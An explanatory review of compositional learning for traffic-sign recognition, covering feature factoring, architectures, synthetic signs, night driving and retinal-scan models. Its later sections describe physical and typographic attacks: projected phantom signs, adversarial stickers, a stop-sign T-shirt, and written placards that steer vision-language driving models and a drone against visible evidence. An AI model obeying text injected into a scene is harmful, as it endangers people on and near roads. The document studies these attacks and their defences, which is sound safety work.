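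Collecting images from the web does not guarantee this kind of coverage. Uselis's team counted pairs of adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images. Most pairs did not occur, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

### Features that add up

The team also looked for a structure inside the networks that would explain success on new pairs. A hidden layer describes each image by a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors are linearly factored if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector per value:

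*u*(octagon, blue) = *u*(octagon) + *u*(blue).

The table gives a made-up example with two numbers per vector.

| | Red = (0, 2) | Blue = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Octagon = (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 5) |
| Circle = (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |

If blue octagons never occur in training, the other three combinations still determine their vector, because (3, 2) − (1, 2) + (1, 5) = (3, 5). A classifier that outputs "octagon" whenever the first number is above 2 will therefore recognise the blue octagon.

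If the network instead gave blue octagons the vector (1.5, 6), the same classifier would label them circles. A classifier trained on all four combinations could still separate octagons from circles with a lower threshold of 1.25. The shape would then be decodable from the vectors, but the vectors would not be linearly factored, and the classifier would need examples of blue octagons to classify them correctly.

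Uselis and colleagues proved that two pairs per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that recognises all the other pairs, provided that the vectors factor exactly and the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent. For ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 pairs out of 100. These are enough because there are only 20 value vectors to work out, and they determine the vectors for all 100 pairs.

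The 20 pairs also have to connect all the values. Suppose octagons and circles appear only in red and blue, while triangles and diamonds appear only in yellow and white. Every value then appears in two pairs, but a classifier could treat yellow as evidence for a triangle or a diamond without making any mistakes in training. It might then misread a yellow octagon.

The theorem starts from features that are already factored. Networks without pretraining developed such features only after training on most of the grid:

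| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy of a classifier trained on all pairs | Do the vectors add up? | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | No | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Partly | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Mostly (*R²* above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, both properties can be decoded perfectly, but the network still makes many mistakes on new pairs. Perfect decoding is therefore weak evidence of compositional generalisation. Dankworth's probes for shape and colour in sign classifiers provide only this weak evidence, because the training images already mixed shapes and colours freely.

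Two pairs per value are enough once a network has the features, but it needs most of the pairs to develop them. Pretraining on other images might supply these features. Uselis's team tested this with frozen pretrained networks, using two pairs per value to estimate the vectors. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was perfect. The team also trained small classifiers on the frozen features. All the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all of them still improved with more training pairs.

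### Separate processing for each property

Changing the architecture is another way to stop a model from using one property as a clue to another. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) compared architectures in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* by training more than 5,000 models on six sets of images, most of them computer-generated.

Their images have three to six labelled properties, so a combination can be new to different degrees. A sign, for example, might have a shape, a colour and a symbol. In a mild test, every pair of values has occurred in training and only the complete combination is new. Training includes red octagons, octagons with the word STOP and red signs with the word STOP, but no red octagon with the word STOP. In the strictest test of recombination, some pairs are new as well, so training might include no red octagons. A network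 can pass the mild test by treating "red octagon" as a single unit, but this does not help in the strict one. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% on the milder tests and did poorly on the strict one.

Among ordinary networks, ConvNeXt did best. A design with a separate subnetwork for each property beat it by 21.4% on average, but was four to seven times as large as a single network. The team therefore designed the Attribute Invariant Network, which has a separate first layer and final classifier for each property and shares everything in between. A mistake about colour then changes the first layer for colour but not the one for shape. The separate layers add only 6–16% to the size of the network.

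The table compares three versions of ResNet-18 on new combinations. The figures are percentages of images for which the network named every property correctly.

| Images | One ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Abstract puzzle shapes (I-RAVEN) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Rendered cars (Cars3D) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
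| Scenes of simple solids (CLEVR) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

This scoring method is strict. A network that gets each of five properties right 90% of the time, with independent errors, names all five correctly only 59% of the time. Even so, the differences between the columns are large, and all three designs had the same images and labels. The experiment is good evidence for using separate component detectors, such as Heidemann's network for each concept on German signs.

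Separate subnetworks still failed on a quarter to a half of the new combinations. A subnetwork for shape receives the whole image, so it can use colour as a clue to shape if the two are correlated in the training data. Longer training did not help ordinary networks, which gave similar results after up to 240 times as many steps.

Camposampiero's team found that networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, whereas Uselis's team found that pretraining helped. Camposampiero's team retrained the whole network on the restricted set of combinations, which may have overwritten useful features. Uselis's team froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small classifier on top. CLIP and DINOv2, the strongest models in Uselis's tests, had also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains.

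### Two meanings of scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks handle new combinations once the data and the network are large enough, which seems to contradict Uselis and colleagues. The July version had a stronger title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, which the team softened by October.

Their main experiment used mathematical functions rather than images. Each task was a function built from up to *K* components out of a stock of *M*, so the number of possible tasks grew roughly as *Mᴷ*. The network received a description of the task and an input, and had to compute the function's output. With more training tasks, the networks became accurate on tasks the team had withheld. The number of training tasks needed for an *R²* above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks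 also did better when they had enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

When Redhardt and colleagues combined 16 components up to three at a time, the networks' *R²* on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing the task, including sentences and worked examples. A linear decoder could recover the components from the hidden values with an *R²* of 0.90 to 0.99, so the networks had learned to represent the components without any architecture that separated them. The team also proved that the number of neurons a network needs to approximate all the tasks grows only in proportion to *M*, so learning the components takes far less capacity than memorising every combination.

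The apparent contradiction comes mostly from two meanings of "scale". Uselis's team added images of the same pairs, while Redhardt's team added new combinations. Both found that variety was essential. Redhardt's team likewise requires that every component occurs in training and that no group of components always appears separately from the rest, as in the yellow octagon example.

Uselis's networks needed more than 75% of the combinations in a small grid, whereas Redhardt's could manage with a small fraction of a very large set of tasks. The size of the set explains part of this difference. One per cent of a million tasks is still 10,000 tasks. If each task uses three of 32 components, each component appears in more than 900 of them on average. By contrast, training on 75% of the pairs in a grid of ten shapes and ten colours shows each shape in only seven or eight colours.

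*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect with the share of combinations used for training held constant. Robots learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on one third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, they trained on 60 of 180 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of the new ones. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, they trained on 16 of 48 commands and succeeded on 29% of the new ones. Each verb had about ten training commands in the larger set and about four in the smaller one.

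In Redhardt's main experiment, the networks usually received a direct description of the components, whereas a model that reads signs first has to find them in the pixels. Ordinary road signs also vary so little that more driving video would mostly add pictures of the same combinations.

### Breaking complex signs into units

Large signs over city roads vary more. If a six-lane sign can show any of six arrows for each lane, it has 6⁶ = 46,656 possible arrangements, even without bus lanes or hours of operation. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot cover them. In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) instead trained vision-language models to break such signs into units.

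The four types of unit are direction, lane, notice and construction. Each unit is a short list of named entries, which for a lane include the turn, the type of vehicle and the hours. A sign can contain several units. A few entries describe the whole image, such as whether something covers part of the sign.

Models have to attach each entry to the right notice. One sign in the study bans all trucks from 6:00 to 22:00 on a particular road, and trucks of 1.5 tonnes or more at night. Before the extra training, one model read the text but wrongly put both periods into a single notice and applied the weight limit to both.

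Wang and colleagues labelled the units on 726 Chinese signs and trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and Pangu-MM, in three steps:

1. The original model writes a description of each sign. Training examples then consist of this description followed by the correct decomposition.
2. The trained model writes better descriptions, which replace the old ones, and the original model trains again on the improved examples.
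3. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers for each sign, and training favours those with higher rewards.

The reward depends on the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn the model's decomposition into the correct one. If the edits have a total cost of *d*, the reward with the published settings is

*R* = 0.5 − 0.5 · tanh(*d*/5).

A perfect answer scores 0.5, an answer with a penalty of 5 scores about 0.12, and an answer in the wrong format scores 0. Lanes must be listed from left to right, but notices can be in any order.

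The test used 195 other signs. People marked the written descriptions, accepting only those that covered every element of the sign, and a program checked the decompositions.

| Model | Extra training | Correct descriptions (%) | Correct decompositions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | None | 68.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 65.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 48.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5,000 descriptions | 58.1 | 37.9 |
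| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SignReasoner | 73.2 | 84.1 |
| Pangu-MM-7B | None | 54.1 | 43.0 |
| Pangu-MM-7B | 5,000 descriptions | 70.9 | 43.0 |
| Pangu-MM-7B | SignReasoner | 80.0 | 84.1 |

After SignReasoner training, both small models beat general models ten times their size. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better without extra training.

Most of Qwen's improvement at decomposing signs came from training on the 726 decompositions without descriptions, which raised its score from 37.9% to 74.9%. Adding descriptions raised it to 77.9%, and improving them raised it to 83.1%. A third round of descriptions slightly lowered the score. Reinforcement learning added one point, which is two of the 195 signs. In a separate comparison, removing the division into units within a sign lowered the score by 3 to 4 points.

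Part of the jump must come from learning the required format, since the program rejects any answer it cannot parse. The written descriptions cannot be rejected this way, and they improved by about 25 points for both models. Qwen's descriptions improved most on lane signs, from 42.7% to 76.9%, and on direction signs, from 47.1% to 71.0%. They barely changed on notices and got slightly worse on construction signs, although the test included only 14 of those.

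The comparison with 5,000 descriptions is less clear. Wang's team writes that training on descriptions alone often lowered the decomposition scores, but the published scores are identical to those of the untrained models in all four categories. The comparison is more convincing for the quality of descriptions, which 726 decompositions improved more than 5,000 human-checked descriptions did, by 15 points for Qwen and 9 for Pangu. But each decomposition takes more work to label, and the team chose the 726 signs for their diversity. They did not test a random selection, which would show how much the choice mattered.

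Wang and colleagues also did not deliberately withhold combinations of units. The test photographs are new, but some may contain arrangements that occur in training. SignReasoner therefore supports the claim that labelled components reduce the data needed more strongly than the claim that models can handle new combinations. The study used cropped pictures, so the models did not have to find the signs in a street scene.

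SignReasoner uses one end-to-end network to produce the whole decomposition, so the components appear in its output but are not separate parts of the model. An engineer can check each entry, and the model can describe signs outside any predefined list of classes. But it has no independent detectors whose results could reveal a wrong entry.

### Signs from other countries

A sign reader must also recognise familiar signs that look different in another country. Zhao and colleagues tested this ability by leaving out one collection of signs at a time from their worldwide dataset. To test on Polish signs, for example, they removed the Polish collection and all other training images from the same region.

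CLIP did best on nine of the ten collections and averaged 93.5%, compared with 91.4% for ConvNeXt and 89.0% for ResNet50. The gap was largest on Polish signs, where CLIP scored 97.2% and ResNet50 84.6%. The exception was German signs, where ResNet50 reached 94.9% without any German training images, slightly above CLIP's 94.3%. A good network trained on German images exceeds 99%.

CLIP also led on images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, with 93.1% against 87.7% for ResNet50. This lead and its smaller drop on rare classes make CLIP the most reliable of the 19 models in the benchmark. But the foreign signs belong to classes that also occur in other countries, so the test covers new versions of known signs, not new combinations of components.

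Models pretrained on images and text still needed sign images. The table shows the accuracy of three vision-language models on the 454 classes. The descriptions state when a sign is used and the rule it expresses.

| Model | No sign training, class names only (%) | No sign training, with descriptions (%) | Trained on signs with descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6 | 9.7 | 95.8 |
| BLIP | 14.3 | 17.5 | 94.8 |
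| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 97.0 |

Random guessing would score about 0.2%, so the models did better than chance, but not well enough to be useful. Descriptions helped only a little when the models had not been trained on signs. Adding descriptions at test time lowered accuracy when a model had been trained on class names alone, from 95.5% to 67.4% for CLIP. These models are several years old, so the low scores do not show what current models can do.

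The descriptions also cover a sign's setting and meaning instead of its appearance, so the experiment does not directly test compositional generalisation on signs. A direct test would check whether a model could recognise an unfamiliar sign from the words "blue octagon with a white hand".

### From day to night

Night changes every component of a sign at once. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* trains sign-recognition systems on daytime pictures from India and tests them on Indian roads at night. The systems include YOLO-TS, a specialised sign detector, and LENS-Net, which combines a detector that adjusts the brightness of each image with a classifier that uses a frozen CLIP network and estimates the sign's shape and colour.

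LENS-Net divides its shape prediction among several shapes. It might give 85% to a circle, 10% to an octagon and 5% to other shapes. It passes this mixture to the rest of the classifier, so an uncertain outline can still contribute to the answer.

The table gives results, in per cent, on eight classes that occur in both the daytime and night-time collections. Detection is scored by mean average precision, and classification by accuracy on signs that people had already located.

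| Training images | Detection, YOLO-TS | Detection, LENS-Net | Classification, YOLO-TS | Classification, LENS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.3 | 5.9 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Day and night in equal numbers | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 89.0 |
| Night | 92.1 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 |

When trained only on daytime images, both detectors missed nearly all the signs, so even a good classifier would have had few signs to classify. Classification performance declined less, and LENS-Net's declined the least. Its advantage over YOLO-TS disappeared once the training data included night-time images. This fits the idea that components and pretraining help most when suitable examples are missing, although the experiment does not separate the effect of shape and colour from that of CLIP.

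The result may exaggerate the effect of darkness, because the daytime pictures came from a different collection and the cameras, roads and labelling may have differed too. The night-time dataset includes 1,012 daytime images from the same routes. Testing the daytime models on these would have separated the effect of darkness from the effects of the other differences.

The full benchmark has 41 classes, including damaged signs and advertisements that a system could mistake for signs. The next table shows each classifier's overall accuracy and its average recall, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

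| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 69.9 | 47.8 |
| CLIP | 82.5 | 68.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small convolutional network) | 89.1 | 75.4 |
| YOLO-TS | 89.7 | 74.4 |
| LENS-Net | 88.4 | 79.3 |

LENS-Net was best on rare classes and slightly behind two other networks overall. CLIP led in Zhao's benchmark, but here EfficientNet-B0 beat it on both measures with about 1% of its parameters. The researchers attribute LENS-Net's gains to vision-language pretraining rather than its more complex architecture. But CLIP also had that pretraining and did much worse, so how LENS-Net uses the pretraining must matter too.

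### Drawing the missing examples

A developer who lacks pictures of a sign can also generate them. Every official sign has a published design, so a computer can place that design in many scenes and label each picture automatically. Generating pictures is a direct alternative to compositional learning, because it makes up for scarce photographs without changing the end-to-end classifier.

In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) produced 105,500 artificial images this way, 500 for each of 211 German signs. They started with clean drawings, faded the colours and marked areas for dirt and old stickers. A neural network trained on just over 200 worn signs turned these marks into realistic damage. The team shuffled the colours and cut the training signs into patches so that the network could learn to add wear to signs of any shape. Rendering software then placed each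 sign on a pole in one of 327 surroundings and added camera effects such as noise, glare and motion blur.

To measure how well the images prepare a network for real photographs, Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on different collections and tested it on GTSRB:

| Training images | Accuracy on real German signs (%) |
|---|---|
| Real photographs (GTSRB) | 99.9 |
| Synset Signset Germany | 98.3 |
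| CATERED, an earlier artificial dataset | 76.4 |

Training without any real photographs of the test collection's signs thus gave about the same accuracy as the single convolutional network in the 2011 competition, which had trained on real photographs. The 1.6-point gap still means 17 errors per thousand images instead of one. The result for CATERED shows how much image quality matters. Its images came from a driving simulator, and Sielemann's team thinks the more realistic surfaces in its own images explain much of the difference.

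The test on real photographs covered only the 43 common classes in GTSRB. For the other 168 signs, some of them introduced in 2020, the network was tested only on more artificial images, where it reached high accuracy. Scores on real photographs of rare signs would be more informative, because those are the signs for which developers need artificial data. Sielemann and colleagues are also cautious about using artificial images to test a finished system, because such a test has to predict how often the system will fail on real roads. Their software does not simulate the reflective coating that makes signs shine in headlights, so it is least suited to night driving.

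For a single new sign, generating 500 pictures may be easier than designing and checking new component detectors. The two methods also work well together. Sielemann's images follow the official designs, but the same software could render blue octagons, or octagons with other words, like the impossible signs Dankworth's team generated. Such pictures would supply the variety that Uselis's and Redhardt's networks needed and that real roads lack.

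## What happens when text or shape misleads?

Correctly detected components can still lead to a wrong decision. If a person wears a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign on it, detectors for the octagon, the colour red and the word STOP should all respond, even though the T-shirt doesn't require the car to stop. The decision depends on whether a stop sign applies to the car, which these detectors don't determine.

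Stickers that make a network mislabel a sign exploit a weakness in the network, while a convincing picture of a sign exploits the network's normal function. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes this distinction for false lane markings projected onto a road. A more accurate detector resists the stickers better but detects the pictured sign even more reliably.

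### Which other components would help

| Situation | What the detectors find | What could prevent the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The word STOP on a billboard or the back of a lorry | The word, but no octagon | Requiring the octagon |
| A stop sign in another language | A red octagon, but a different word | Accepting a red octagon alone |
| A stop sign with a worn or covered word | A red octagon, but no word | Accepting a red octagon alone |
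| A speed limit with unreadable digits | A circle that many signs share | Nothing else on the sign |
| A picture of a whole stop sign on a T-shirt or lorry | All three components | The surroundings |
| A stop sign held by a road worker | All three components | The surroundings and the worker's gestures |
| A stop sign with a plate that exempts some traffic | All three components | Reading the plate |

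The text-only rule that Metagol learned in 2023 fails in the first three situations. Requiring both the octagon and the word would fix only the first, whereas accepting any red octagon would fix all three. The colour is necessary because the bare back of a stop sign is also an octagon. The red-octagon rule would still miss the circular stop signs that the 1968 treaty allows.

In the last three situations, the detectors agree and are all correct, so changing how many must respond makes no difference. The missing information is outside the sign or on a second sign beneath it.

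*bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that commercial driver-assistance systems ignored a sign's colour and surroundings when identifying it, even though they had this information. Research detectors can also tolerate missing features. *MAGIC* (2024) describes earlier work in which an image generator drew stop signs without some of their usual shape, colour, text or pattern, and detectors often still reported a stop sign. This tolerance helps with worn signs, but it also lets a detector accept things that no driver would take for a sign.

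### T-shirts, school buses and road workers

The T-shirt is a real case. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how the video maker Jason Carr stopped driverless taxis by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. CarExpert reports that some viewers objected that the taxis had stopped for a pedestrian in the road, so Carr tried again from the footpath. A taxi also drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt, which is better evidence against the objection because he was still there when he hid it.

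Carr suggested that the taxis may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, according to Carscoops. If so, stopping was a sensible response to an ambiguous scene, because a car that ignored every stop sign attached to a person would also ignore signs held by real road workers. His videos show that the surroundings did not reliably keep the taxis from treating the shirt as a stop sign, but one person's videos are not enough to tell how often the shirt works.

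Real workers cause difficulties too. Futurism describes a video in which a Waymo taxi jerked to a halt and did not turn left while a construction worker gave it hand signals and pointed a stop sign at it. The cause is unclear, but the sign and the gestures may have conflicted, in which case a better sign detector would not have helped.

Engineers at Tesla met many such cases. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, about stop signs waved by workers, mounted on school buses or paired with other signs. Roboflow (2020) draws on another of his talks to add stop signs that apply only under certain conditions and ones that do not require the car to stop.

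Leaves over a sign caused a different problem because they can hide both the word and part of the outline. Tesla's engineers noticed that the boxes their software drew around such signs flickered. They trained a model to find partly hidden signs, sent it to customers' cars, and got back tens of thousands of similar images for further training. This end-to-end remedy for a rare case depends on having a large fleet. A developer without one has more reason to use components such as shape and text, but still needs examples of workers, buses and plates to train the system on what each means for the car.

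A car can identify a sign correctly and still misjudge its distance. *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) describes reports from Tesla owners that larger stop signs made their cars stop too early. One possible explanation is that the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size. In that case, if a sign is 20% wider than the software assumes, the estimated distance would be about 17% too short.

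### Signs made of light

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, studied "phantoms", flat images from a projector or screen that a car treats as real. They tested two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS): the autopilot of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver.

A stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a roadside screen made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. The team has reported its duration as both 125 and 500 milliseconds, and a driver could miss it at either length. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications for both displayed and projected signs. When the team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour.

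The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a pedestrian made only of projected light. Nassi and colleagues think the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating an object as real even if only the camera detected it. Under this policy, anyone who can fool the camera can make the car brake.

These demonstrations used a few products from 2020 or earlier, so they don't measure how often current cars make this mistake. But they show that the mistake can make a car brake as well as produce a wrong label.

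### Four checks on whether a sign is real

The same team built a defence called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. Once an ordinary detector has found a sign, four small convolutional networks examine different properties:

- **Context.** This network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- **Surface.** This one receives the sign in full colour and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
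- **Light.** This one receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- **Depth.** This one receives the movement of each part of the picture between video frames. As the car moves, near objects shift more than distant ones.

A fifth network combines the internal values of the other four and predicts whether the sign is real. This is also compositional learning, but the components describe how the sign is present in the scene instead of which sign it is.

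The team recorded real signs on city streets at night, along with phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%, so GhostBusters missed about a quarter as many. The comparison slightly favours GhostBusters, because its context network had also trained on some 20,000 extra pictures of roads. At least one of its four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of the images, which suggests that they provide different evidence.

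Phantoms succeeded against seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. Adding GhostBusters reduced the average success rate to below 1%. Under eight white-box attacks on the networks, the committee was on average more than 50% more accurate than any single member. Attackers also face physical limits, because they control the projected pixels but not the bricks behind them or the headlights that wash them out.

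The main uncertainty is how often the defence would reject a real sign. The test set had 5,108 images, and only some contained real signs. Even if all of them had contained real signs and been independent, zero rejections would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day would ignore a real one every two or three weeks. The test phantoms also came from the same recordings as the training phantoms, so phantoms on new surfaces or in daylight might be harder to detect.

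GhostBusters would probably have more difficulty rejecting a sign printed on a T-shirt than a projected one. Cloth reflects light normally, and depth helps little because real signs are flat too. The remaining cues are the folds in the fabric and the surroundings. But a sign held by a worker also appears next to a person instead of on a pole, so a context network that has learned to reject the shirt might also reject the worker's sign. Telling them apart requires more specific components, such as a pole in the person's hand, a reflective jacket or traffic cones.

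### Do laboratory attacks carry over to products?

Most published attacks target networks that researchers trained or downloaded themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack with altered signs on a commercial sign reader. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later tested several published attacks on four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models.

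The attacks aimed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph limit from the car. The team reproduced three published methods, including the RP2 stickers, and designed each against two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign. The team tested each combination by driving past the sign three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the two successes came from RP2, whose original paper reported only 18.9%, so a product can also be more vulnerable than the research models.

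Memory may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once on such a car, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

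Suppose the approach to a sign contains *m* such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

*xᵐ* for hiding a sign, and *1 − (1 − x)ᵐ* for creating one.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are about 3% and 97%. A score averaged over single video frames would be 50% for both.

The team applied this calculation to white-box attacks on research models, using success rates measured at different distances from a real printed sign. SIB and FTE are the other two published methods.

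| Method for hiding a stop sign | Average over distances (%) | Estimate for a car with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

Memory helps a car resist stickers on a real sign, but it makes a brief false sign more dangerous because the car may keep responding after the image has gone. Against a car with memory, the version of SIB that creates false signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% on unfamiliar models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a sign.

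Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also recognised the stop sign in all 18 of its attacked runs. The formula may understate the danger of hiding attacks, because a sticker that fools a car at one distance probably tends to fool it at the next. Both successful combinations worked on every run, which fits this pattern.

The test conditions favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in bright sun. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it has many chances to recognise the sign. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three times in about one case in sixteen. And nobody designed the attacks against these cars. The results are good evidence that published attack rates do not apply directly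 to products, but weaker evidence that the products are secure.

### Words that override the picture

Models that read text as well as recognise objects can also be misled by written words. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and was using written words to classify images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated how this happens inside the network and found single units that respond both to a thing and to its name. For example, one unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man.

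Such a unit combines two kinds of evidence that a sign reader should keep separate. As a simplified example, suppose the score for each possible answer is the sum of the evidence from an object's appearance and the evidence from any writing. An apple's appearance might add 3 to the score for "apple". If a paper label adds 4 to the score for "iPod", the network answers "iPod", although nothing in the picture looks like one. CLIP made this mistake with a labelled apple, according to HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021). Once the network has added the two kinds of evidence, later layers may not be able to separate them.

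Vision-language models for driving can be misled in the same way, with larger consequences because their text output can control a vehicle. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading written signs on models that steer vehicles. The signs changed up to 81.8% of decisions by DriveLM, which answers questions about a road scene before choosing an action. On a small real vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. The signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish.

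The clearest comparison comes from a simulated drone that always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no misleading sign. When the debris-covered roof had a sign labeling it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The debris was still visible, so the text outweighed correct visual evidence.

These figures are for signs that the researchers had optimised, and some plain signs had no effect. The models included GPT-4o and InternVL, which newer models have replaced. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) finds that models differ in how strongly words in an image affect them, so a defence that works for one may fail for another. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies a different risk from wrong answers, in which text in a scene makes a model reason for too long and can delay a robot's response.

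Making models ignore text would remove the weakness, but it would also prevent them from reading speed limits. More attention to text may even help against some attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested ContraNet, a defence that flags mismatches between an image's content and the classifier's label. ContraNet caught false signs without text but missed those containing text, even when people might not be able to read it. The researchers suggest making models rely more on textual features, so that attackers have to reproduce these features convincingly too. This could work against badly drawn fake signs, but not against a clearly written instruction.

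Burbano and colleagues discuss three kinds of defence but did not test them: filters that find text in the image or injected commands in the output, further training against misleading signs, and provable defences like those for adversarial patches. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources would work in a home, but a car on a public road has to respond to workers it has never encountered.

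A compositional sign reader limits the problem by restricting the effect of each word. If STOP counts only inside a red octagon and no rule mentions "proceed", a placard reading "proceed" has no effect. However, the car also cannot follow a new written instruction from a road worker, and the ability to do so is one reason for using a vision-language model. Burbano's team argues that the vehicle should instead judge whether an instruction suits the vehicle's surroundings and task. For example, a separate pedestrian detector could block any instruction to drive on while someone is crossing.

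## Does decomposition help outside traffic signs?

Traffic signs suit compositional learning because road authorities make them from a few standard parts and publish the list. Eye scans, distorted letters and traffic have no such list, so developers in all three fields have had to choose the components themselves. The amount of data this saved depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison.

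### An eye scan in two stages

Optical coherence tomography uses near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) divides the reading of these scans between two networks. The first labels each point of the scan as one of 15 classes, which cover normal tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second receives only this tissue map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation. The first network corresponds to the component detectors *g*, and the second to the rule *h*. Unlike the Surrey team's rule, this *h* needs a lot of training data.

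To train the first network, people outlined the tissues in only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which took as much work as outlining 21 complete scans. The second network learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, each labeled with the correct referral. The final system combines five copies of each network.

On 997 new patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts, working from the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%. That difference could be due to chance, but the system was significantly better than the other six. When the experts could also use a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

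Splitting the task into two stages does not explain this accuracy. De Fauw's team also trained a network with the second stage's design to predict the referral directly from the raw scan, and it had the same 5.5% error rate. This network evidently did not need the millions of labelled scans that the team had argued end-to-end networks typically need. On the original scanner, the two-stage design therefore saved no data, and it also needed the 877 outlined scans.

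### Moving to a new scanner

The benefit appeared when the images came from the hospital's other main type of scanner, made by a different manufacturer. The original system's error rate on these images was 46.6%, because the first network misclassified unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina. The team outlined tissues in 152 scans from this scanner, retrained the first network on the old and new scans together, and left the second network unchanged.

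| Scanner | Outlined scans added | Referral labels added | Error before retraining (%) | Error after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 877 | 14,884 | – | 5.5 |
| Second | 152 | 0 | 46.6 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6 | 0 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

The 3.4% error rate comes from 4 errors in 116 patients, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The result for the third scanner is even weaker. If the team tested on all 61 scans it had, errors fell from ten to six.

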